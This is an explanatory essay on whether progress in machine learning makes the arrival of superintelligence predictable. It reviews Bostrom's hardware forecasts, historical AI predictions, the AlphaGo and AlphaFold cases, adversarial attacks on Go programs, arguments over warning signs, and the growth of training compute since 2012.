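# Whether rapid progress in machine learning makes the arrival of superintelligence predictable

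## What it would take to predict superintelligence from progress in AI

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts wisdom and skill in dealing with other people among these fields, as well as creative work in science. A chess program does not qualify, however strong it is. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community, because each does many things worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community.

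Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, lists eight different definitions of AGI. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, another requires parity with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and another requires an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Two people who both predict AGI for 2035 may therefore be predicting different events.

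Most current work towards either goal uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a system's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data or experience instead of writing the rules by hand. To train a spam filter, for example, a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the filter sorts thousands of messages the same way people already have. In reinforcement learning, the system gains experience by trying actions, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to favour actions that lead to a reward, such as winning a game. The fitted system is called a model, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

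Scores on many benchmarks have risen quickly, and the compute behind them has grown along fairly regular curves. People disagree about whether these curves can be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive, partly because so much has to be true before anyone can extrapolate a date from them.

### Doubling times and straight lines

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for its largest model this year and doubles the amount every year. After ten years it will use 1,024 units. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of one year. On a linear scale, the curve looks almost flat and then rises steeply towards the end, wherever the chart ends, so the latest years always look like the start of an explosion. On a logarithmic scale, equal multiples have equal height, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024, and the same figures form a straight line.

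If the company starts with an amount C₀ that doubles every d years, the amount after t years is C = C₀ × 2^(t/d). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ C = log₂ C₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. Extrapolation means extending that line beyond the data, on the assumption that whatever produced it continues. The amount then reaches a threshold T after d × log₂(T/C₀) years.

That formula is not very sensitive to errors in the threshold. If the company needs a million units instead of the thousand it expected, the wait grows from ten years to twenty. Errors in the doubling time matter more because they change the whole wait in proportion. If each doubling takes eighteen months instead of a year, the ten years become fifteen. The tolerance for errors in the threshold explains much of the appeal of using exponential trends to predict dates, but it helps only if the predicted event corresponds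 to some level of the quantity being measured.

### From a trend to a date

Bostrom's paper, for example, estimates when supercomputers would match the processing power of the human brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Bostrom's low estimate for the brain was 100 trillion, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the workings of the retina. His high estimate was about 100,000 trillion, based on the number of neurons, the synapses on each, the rate at which they signal and the information in each signal. The supercomputer was about six doublings short of the low estimate and about sixteen short of the high one. Using doubling times of twelve and eighteen months, Bostrom predicted that supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold difference between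 the estimates therefore changed the predicted date by only eleven to sixteen years.

The hardware Bostrom had forecast arrived on time. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations per second, well past Moravec's figure, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. He had never claimed that hardware was enough. He had allowed up to a decade more for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and had made a separate "wild guess" of fifteen years for neuroscience to work out the brain's basic principles. Only the hardware part of his forecast came from a measured trend.

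An argument from trends to a date for superintelligence needs four steps:

1. Inputs such as compute keep growing.
2. Scores on tests rise with the inputs.
3. The scores stand for general ability.
4. General ability passes a known threshold.

Each step can hold while the next one fails. By 2005 the inputs had grown on schedule, but there had been little progress toward general AI. In other cases the scores rise, but their meaning is in doubt. Sarma and colleagues say the relationship between what benchmarks measure and general intelligence is unclear, partly because test questions leak into training data. In a study they cite, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on a widely used exam benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Developers also tend to aim at whatever score the field is watching, which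 makes that score a worse measure of anything else.

Even if the scores track general ability, the threshold is still a problem because general ability has no agreed unit comparable to operations per second. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats humans in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. "Much smarter than the best human brains" is even harder to place on a scale whose top mark is a human expert. Bostrom argued that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence because faster chips alone would speed up its thinking, and AI systems would help build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). He may well be right, but he did not extrapolate this from anything he had measured.

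As one would expect, confidence drops along this chain in the RAND report. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as "high", the continuation of scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute) as "medium", and specific timeline predictions as "low". The ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, so a "high" rating for compute trends does not guarantee any particular date.

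### Four things that might be predictable

People who call AI progress predictable may mean its direction, its rate, the order of its milestones or the date of one of them. Someone who forecasts the direction claims only that systems will be more capable in five years than they are today, while someone who forecasts the rate also claims how fast some measure will rise. One can predict the order without the dates, for example by agreeing with Bostrom that human-level AI comes first and superintelligence soon afterwards without knowing when either will come. The date is the hardest to predict because it requires a rate of progress, the distance remaining and some assurance that nothing else stands in the way.

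Whether the rate of progress in AI can be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive depends largely on a distinction that Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, draw between grind and insight. Grind is progress made through a lot of work and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is their extreme case, because the efforts of a great many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Progress that depends on insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know what the proof has to establish. People who argue "Moore's law, hence AI" treat the whole problem as grind. Armstrong and Sotala, who list Bostrom's paper as an example of this type of argument, object that those who use it often never show that no new insight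 is needed.

Progress can be fast without being predictable. Bostrom's range of six to sixteen doublings would take nine to twenty-four years at eighteen months per doubling, or six to sixteen years at twelve months. Faster growth brings both ends of the range nearer and narrows it by five years, but the late end is still more than two and a half times as far away as the early end. If the obstacle is a missing idea, or if nobody can set an upper limit on the number of doublings, faster growth may bring the early end nearer but do little to the late one.

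Forecasts can change greatly during a period of rapid progress, as those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, show. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median, the year by which he thought arrival was as likely as not, as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first two are rough conversions from probabilities he had given for 2040 and the event was not always the same (in November 2020 it was a "point of no return"). Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 he moved to a later date, around 2030. They regard such revisions as healthy, which seems fair. Still, his median had moved some forty years earlier in under five years, and it would be odd to describe the date as known at any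 point along the way.

Kokotajlo's work represents the first of three positions, which is that the trends give a usable date, with wide margins and frequent revision. The second is that superintelligence may be near but nobody can date its arrival. Bostrom eventually came close to this view. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50% and wrote of "great uncertainty about whether and when it might happen", but urged readers to take the possibility of arrival by then seriously. The third position is that present trends do not lead to superintelligence at all. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that the language models behind much of the recent progress cannot reach even human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan.

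### The record of earlier predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which does not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The data gave more support to the claim that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than other people, and that recent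 predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

Neither conclusion has held up well. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) found that the spreadsheet column thought to identify experts almost certainly recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, but Sarma and colleagues (2026) still repeat the original finding without the correction.

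In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival of human-level AI, identifies a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. By 2012 a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed. A forecast made in 2000 for 2040 could not count as failed, however poor its reasoning, so the failed group over-represents early predictions with short horizons. AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that they had similar horizons. This counts mildly against the predictions, since forecasters who learned from events might be expected to change their answers. But AI Impacts adds that on some reasonable views about the date, the horizon would stay the same after years without AI. The six predictions from before 1980 were all relatively optimistic, but a larger early survey, with 63 respondents,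 had a median of fifty years.

The sample of predictions is small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version that leaves out duplicates and entries not about general AI, and contains 65 predictions. Its median date on Armstrong and Sotala's measure was still 2030. By comparison, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. People who volunteered predictions in public also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, perhaps because those with exciting views are keener to publish them.

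Some of the original case for caution still holds. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by occupation, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. He still saw a preference for that range, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The stronger argument for caution doesn't depend on this data. Experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait a whole career without finding out. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts, building models and publishing interim predictions that people can check against events. Some forecasters had done this by 2012, but the two found that a surprisingly large number had not.

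## Go and protein folding, two early surprises

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go became the next big test for AI. Over the next two decades, predictions of how long it would take a program to beat the best human players ranged from a few years to more than a century. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, did so in March 2016. The result and its date are undisputed, and the forecasters used different methods, so we can check which methods worked.

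### The forecasts

In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut guessed that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", for a computer to beat humans at Go. He had some reason to be pessimistic, since a Go player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn and a chess player about 35. Four moves therefore lead to some 1.6 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to look as far ahead in Go as chess programs did in chess. Even then, it would have been hard to tell which position was best. Chess programs could roughly evaluate a position by adding up the values of the pieces, but nobody had a comparable formula for Go. One of the strongest Go programs, The Many Faces of Go, relied on 1,100 patterns that its author had entered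 by hand, and Hut thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program after a few months.

These obstacles all applied to the methods of 1997. In 2006 programmers introduced a better method, Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many quick, partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often, so programmers don't have to specify what a good position looks like. The method also let programs benefit from faster computers, which had done little for them since about 2000, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

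Two years later a program called MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a handicap that put nine of its stones on the board before Kim's first move. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Robert Hearn used this match to estimate when such a machine would beat Kim without a handicap. With twice the computation, MoGo won 63% of games against the original version, an advantage of about half a stone. A full stone therefore took two doublings, or four years at the usual pace of Moore's law. Kim expected a hard game at eight stones, so Hearn multiplied eight by four and got thirty-two years, or about 2040. He thought better algorithms might take a decade off.

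Hearn's date was far too late, mainly because his calculation left out software improvements. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), found that the best Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year, four times Hearn's rate, and that better algorithms and better hardware had contributed roughly equally. At that rate, gaining Kim's eight stones would have taken from August 2008 to August 2016, five months after AlphaGo won.

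That is closer than the trend gave reason to expect, because progress was uneven. Grace notes that in an annual challenge match in the 1990s, the handicap at which programs could beat strong young players fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, but did not change over another three-year period. The program Zen19 rose from 1 dan to 5 dan between 2009 and 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. (Dan are the upper grades in Go, and one amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone.) The computer scientist John Tromp won a $1,000 bet that no program would beat him by the end of 2010, then lost a rematch to Zen19 about a year later.

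Forecasters who agreed on how fast Go programs were improving still disagreed about when they would beat the best humans. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote a Go program, extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the same rate of about one dan a year but predicted that beating the world champion would take about a decade. They probably disagreed about how far the programs had to go. Professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones. On the conversion that computer-go.info uses, a top professional is equivalent to a 9-dan amateur, so a 6-dan program has three stones to gain. If each professional grade counts as a full step, the same program has about ten steps to climb, which would explain Bostrom's decade, though he does not show his arithmetic. When programs gain about one stone a year,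 overestimating the gap by one stone adds a year to the forecast.

Other forecasts relied on judgment. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before AlphaGo's match, Miles Brundage recalls asking Michael Bowling about Go in early 2015. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said Go would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had said about ten. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, wrote that most AI experts at the end of 2015 had expected Go to take at least another decade, and DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still makes a similar claim about many of them. But Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion on Go, so it is hard to say how surprised the field was.

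In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, expected to win his own match 5–0, later revised this to 4–1, and lost 1–4. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

### How AlphaGo worked

Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). The system kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, machine-learning models made of many layers of simple connected units.

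DeepMind first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet Go server, and it predicted the human's move about 57% of the time. The researchers then had it play against earlier versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters so that the winning side's moves became more likely. The improved network won over 80% of its games against the original.

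The games it played against itself also supplied the data for the value network, which estimates the probability of winning from a given position. The researchers took about 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained the network to predict who won.

During a match, the tree search combined the two networks. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly simulated a line of play, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

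Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a factor that sets how much weight the second term gets. At first the search follows the policy network's suggestions. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the results of the search itself count for more. At the end of each line, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played out to the finish, and used that average to update Q for every move along the way. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

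The two networks dealt with the two obstacles in the 1997 article. The policy network reduced the 200 possible moves to a few worth examining, and the value network estimated who was ahead, which nobody had managed to program by hand. Both worked well enough that AlphaGo could beat earlier programs without looking ahead at all. Conn quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who found this perhaps more impressive than the victory over Lee.

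DeepMind's later versions needed less human help. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, started from random play and learned without human games. Its only input was the stones on the board, whereas AlphaGo also received some features its designers had chosen. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer played games out to the finish. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves its search favored and the winner of each game, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all hundred games against the version that had defeated Lee.

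AlphaZero also applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, with only the rules of each game built in. Hassabis says it took hours to master chess and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest specialised programs. Having the rules is still a large advantage, because they let the program generate unlimited practice games and determine with certainty who won each one. This is rarely possible with a scientific or political problem.

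### How large the jump was

Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was impressive but argued that people overestimated the jump because they compared programs with very different resources. He compared programs by Elo rating, which predicts that a player rated D points above an opponent will win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of games, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%.

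DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program Brundage could find. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

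DeepMind also had an unusually large team of fifteen to twenty people, some of them experts in computer Go, and a large collection of human games. Most Go programs were the work of one or two people or a university group. Rival programs were already improving with neural networks. Facebook's had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. In Brundage's view, AlphaGo may have come a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on small teams with modest computers, and people should have expected faster progress once a large company took an interest.

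Brundage also made his own forecast. DeepMind had measured how AlphaGo's rating rose with more hardware at two seconds per move. Brundage extended that trend to the equivalent of about five minutes per move, closer to the conditions of the coming match, and got a rating of around 3500, about Lee's level. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. The forecast was right, but DeepMind had also been improving the program for five months, so the match did not isolate the effect of hardware.

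Brundage's correction makes the technical advance look smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make the date more predictable. Someone in 2013 who knew exactly how much extra processors improved Go programs would still have had to guess that Google would buy DeepMind in 2014 and that DeepMind would choose Go.

The ratings are also weaker evidence than a smooth chart suggests. According to computer-go.info, the programs in its records ran on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster of more than a thousand processors, and players' grades came from rating systems that differ considerably. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots ratings from a server on which programs play one another. It shows slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and what Yamashita calls a "big jump" on the full-size board in 2016, but the server was not running between 2012 and 2015, so the graph cannot show how much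 of the gain came gradually during those years. Yamashita found further improvement very hard on the smaller 9-by-9 board, so the jump did not carry over to an easier version of the game.

Progress in computer Go was slow overall. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts at most nineteen years from the first program in 1968 to beginner level, and at least thirty from there to the level of the best human. Brundage had suggested that human skill might occupy a fairly small band of the possible range, since AlphaGo crossed much of that band through hardware alone. Both can be right, because DeepMind crossed only the top of the human range quickly. Anyone watching Go programs since the 1980s had decades of notice that the programs were improving, but much less notice of the final step.

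Andy Jones ran a cleaner test of how skill depends on compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board made of hexagons. He used the same method to train many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The programs barely improved on random play until compute reached a certain level. Their ratings then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until they approached perfect play. In that middle range, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games.

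The compute needed for perfect play also grew regularly with board size, by a factor of about seven for each extra row and column. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones fairly well. Jones also found that programs could make up for less training by searching longer during the game. Ten times as much training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen.

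The Hex results are good evidence that progress becomes predictable once a method exists and people know what counts as winning. They don't help predict when the method will be found. A researcher in 1997 could have measured how The Many Faces of Go improved on faster computers and learned almost nothing about AlphaZero. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Jones measured grind after someone else had supplied the insight.

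### AlphaFold and protein structures

DeepMind next applied neural networks to predicting the shapes of proteins, a scientific problem that was about fifty years old. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence easily, but finding the shape by experiment may take months or years, so they wanted a program that would predict it from the sequence.

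Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested such programs every two years. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have just worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program places close to their correct positions. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results.

In 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest category, proteins with no known relative to use as a template, was around 40. DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in 2018 and scored about 59. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in the same category, and its median across all proteins was 92.4.

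A forecaster who extended the line through the 2016 and 2018 scores would have predicted about 78 for 2020, which was nine points too low, although a trend based on two scores deserves little trust. Earlier scores were no better guide, because the best results on these proteins had improved little over the preceding decade. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worked on the same problem, judged that the 2018 result amounted to roughly two contests' worth of progress in one. That result gave researchers in the field some warning that the pace had changed, but the 2020 result still surprised many of them.

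Hassabis presents AlphaFold as a consequence of AlphaGo, which had convinced him that the technology was ready for science. But the two systems worked quite differently. AlphaGo played against itself and searched a tree of moves, whereas AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from the many protein structures that experimenters had deposited in a public database over several decades, and from comparisons between related sequences in different species. Like Go, protein folding had a clear measure of success and plenty of examples to learn from.

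DeepMind published AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis says more than three million researchers use the database. He and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold predicts protein structures from sequences far better than any human can, but it cannot choose a research question or play Go. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and thinks that broader breakthroughs will need more general systems.

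People who expect trends to lead to superintelligence can fairly point out that similar techniques succeeded in two very different fields within five years. Sceptics can reply that each success required a separate system, built by experts for a well-defined task. In 2016, Brundage likewise saw AlphaGo as progress towards general methods for building narrow systems, and said this need not mean much progress towards a general system.

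### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

Even within Go, a high rating turned out to mean less than people had assumed. Grace had used ratings to date superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. She argued that if the older version could win more than 11% of games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half. The calculation is correct if a single number describes each player's strength against every opponent.

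*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a free Go program, using less than 14% of the compute that had gone into KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a strength well above that of the best humans. But it was a poor Go player, and human amateurs could beat it easily. No set of ratings can represent these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any professional, and an amateur beats the attacker.

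The attacker usually lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and won fourteen of fifteen games against a top program without help from a computer. The attack also worked to some extent against other strong Go programs, so the weakness does not seem to come only from how KataGo was trained.

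Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had been trained on, but new attackers still won roughly 80% to 90% of games against each of the three programs, mostly with variations on the same ring.

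AlphaGo's victory still stands despite these results, since Lee and Ke were playing normal Go and had strong reasons to look for weaknesses. But the results make it harder to infer from an average score that a system is better than humans in every situation the score appears to cover. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires that breadth, so a forecast based on ratings may put its arrival too early.

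### Whether there will be a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, drew a different lesson from cases like Go. The essay appeared in October 2017, in the same week as AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was answering people who thought it too early to work on making AGI safe and preferred to wait until AGI was closer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

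1. People often fail to act on signs of danger because they fear looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it socially acceptable to react.
3. Major technologies often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people building them.
4. No event before AGI will therefore work as an alarm and bring experts to agree that it is near.
5. So anyone who waits for such an event will probably start too late.

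The first two premises rest on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each person looks at the others, sees them trying to appear calm, and stays put. He says an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

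*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* supports the third premise with historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Stuart Russell often cites a related case from September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the remark in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so.

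MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or wait until it is "too late to help much". Yudkowsky adds an argument, also from Russell, that does not depend on dates. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once.

The historical examples show that experts can be badly wrong just before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came. A fair count would include the technologies that seemed decades away and really were, and AI has been one of them for most of its history. Someone who heard an expert say "fifty years" in 1960 would have been wrong to conclude that AGI was about to arrive.

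A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until you get a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty after every failure, so even a reasonable forecast gives you no warning that the 1 is about to come up. If AGI needs one missing idea that somebody might have in any year, forecasting it may be like this. A measured trend is different because progress accumulates. Each stone that Go programs gained left one fewer to gain, which shortened the expected wait.

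Go is therefore a mixed case for Yudkowsky. Coulom, an expert with a leading program of his own, was wrong by about eight years, which fits the third premise. But Yamashita, using a simple trend that anyone could have checked, was off by only one. Brundage took this as support for models over intuition, noting that the few numerical extrapolations were not far off. That is generous, since Hearn also used numbers and was wrong by more than twenty years, and Bostrom's trend gave a date about as late as Coulom's intuition. In 2014 a careful reader could have found forecasts of 2015, 2024 and 2040. Yudkowsky would say this is his point, since it is easy to pick out the right forecaster afterwards. Still, the reader could have rejected Hearn's date at the time, because programs were visibly improving faster than his calculation allowed.

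Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether AlphaGo was a warning about AGI. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero showed how quickly a fairly simple system could overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson expects general intelligence to need many different tools, which people will develop gradually. In *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017), he argued that one simple system doing well at one game is weak evidence of how many tools are still missing, since programmers had found simple solutions to particular problems before. His argument is strong against using AlphaGo to predict when AGI will arrive. It is weaker against AlphaZero, which learned three games with one method, although all three are board games with complete information and fixed rules.

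Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning than Yudkowsky does. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous impact, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller impact. Sudden jumps are most likely in areas where few people have been working, because many companies competing for large profits tend to find the intermediate steps. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years, so a four-year doubling would be a very clear warning.

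Go fits this account fairly well. Before DeepMind took it up, small teams had worked on it with little money, so one company could suddenly spend far more than all of them. The leading AI companies now spend so much that nobody could easily outspend them by a similar margin. But Christiano's argument is more about how gradual progress will be than about when it will happen. The early stages could begin in five years or in fifty, and even if he is right, they might give governments only a few years' warning.

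Grace questioned the fire alarm comparison in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). The students in the smoky room may have taken one another's calm as evidence that there was no fire. If so, better information would have helped them as much as permission to leave. She also points out that people often act on shared dangers without a single alarm. Concern about climate change, for example, built up over decades through research, expert reports and public argument, and many people changed their minds without waiting for everyone else to agree. On this view, partial evidence such as AlphaGo can still persuade people to prepare, even if they remain unsure whether superintelligence is five or fifty years away.

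## The growth of computing power since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold in about five years, doubling every 3.4 months. The trend ran from AlexNet in 2012, the image-recognition network that popularised deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), to AlphaGo Zero, which used more compute than any other AI system whose training outsiders could estimate at the time. If compute had doubled every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

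Forecasters who predict AGI from trends usually start with the growth in computing power. The measurements of this growth have proved more reliable than the first trend fitted to them.

### How OpenAI estimated compute

Few papers stated how much compute the researchers used, so OpenAI calculated it by one of two methods. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the part of OpenAI's analysis that contains the chart and describes the methods, applies both of them to AlexNet.

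The direct way is to count the operations. Each time AlexNet processes an image, it performs about 0.75 billion steps, each made up of a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, because the procedure also has to go backwards through the layers to adjust the parameters. AlexNet's developers went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

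0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Where a paper gave too little detail for this, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the length of training and the share of that speed that programs reach in practice, usually about a third. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. At a third of that speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the true figure. An error of that size hardly matters here, because it is only one or two doublings out of eighteen.

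The growth came partly from faster chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most researchers trained models on one to eight graphics processors. Over the next two years, the largest projects used ten to a hundred.

Some important results needed very little compute. One of OpenAI's examples is the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Its experiments took about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. Someone who watched only the largest training runs in 2017 would have missed the transformer.

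OpenAI thought the growth in computing power might continue for several more years, but warned that no one could tell from past growth how long it would last or what would happen in the meantime.

### The objection from cost

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long developers could afford the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts recorded as OpenAI's original figure. At that rate, compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. A company with a research budget like Google's could spend at most $20 billion on one run, and would reach that limit in about four years. The US government could spend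 perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it spent at the height of the Manhattan Project, and would reach that limit in five or six years. Even specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years.

He concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years. The exact budgets hardly matter to this argument, because at these rates a tenfold larger budget would extend the trend by little more than a year.

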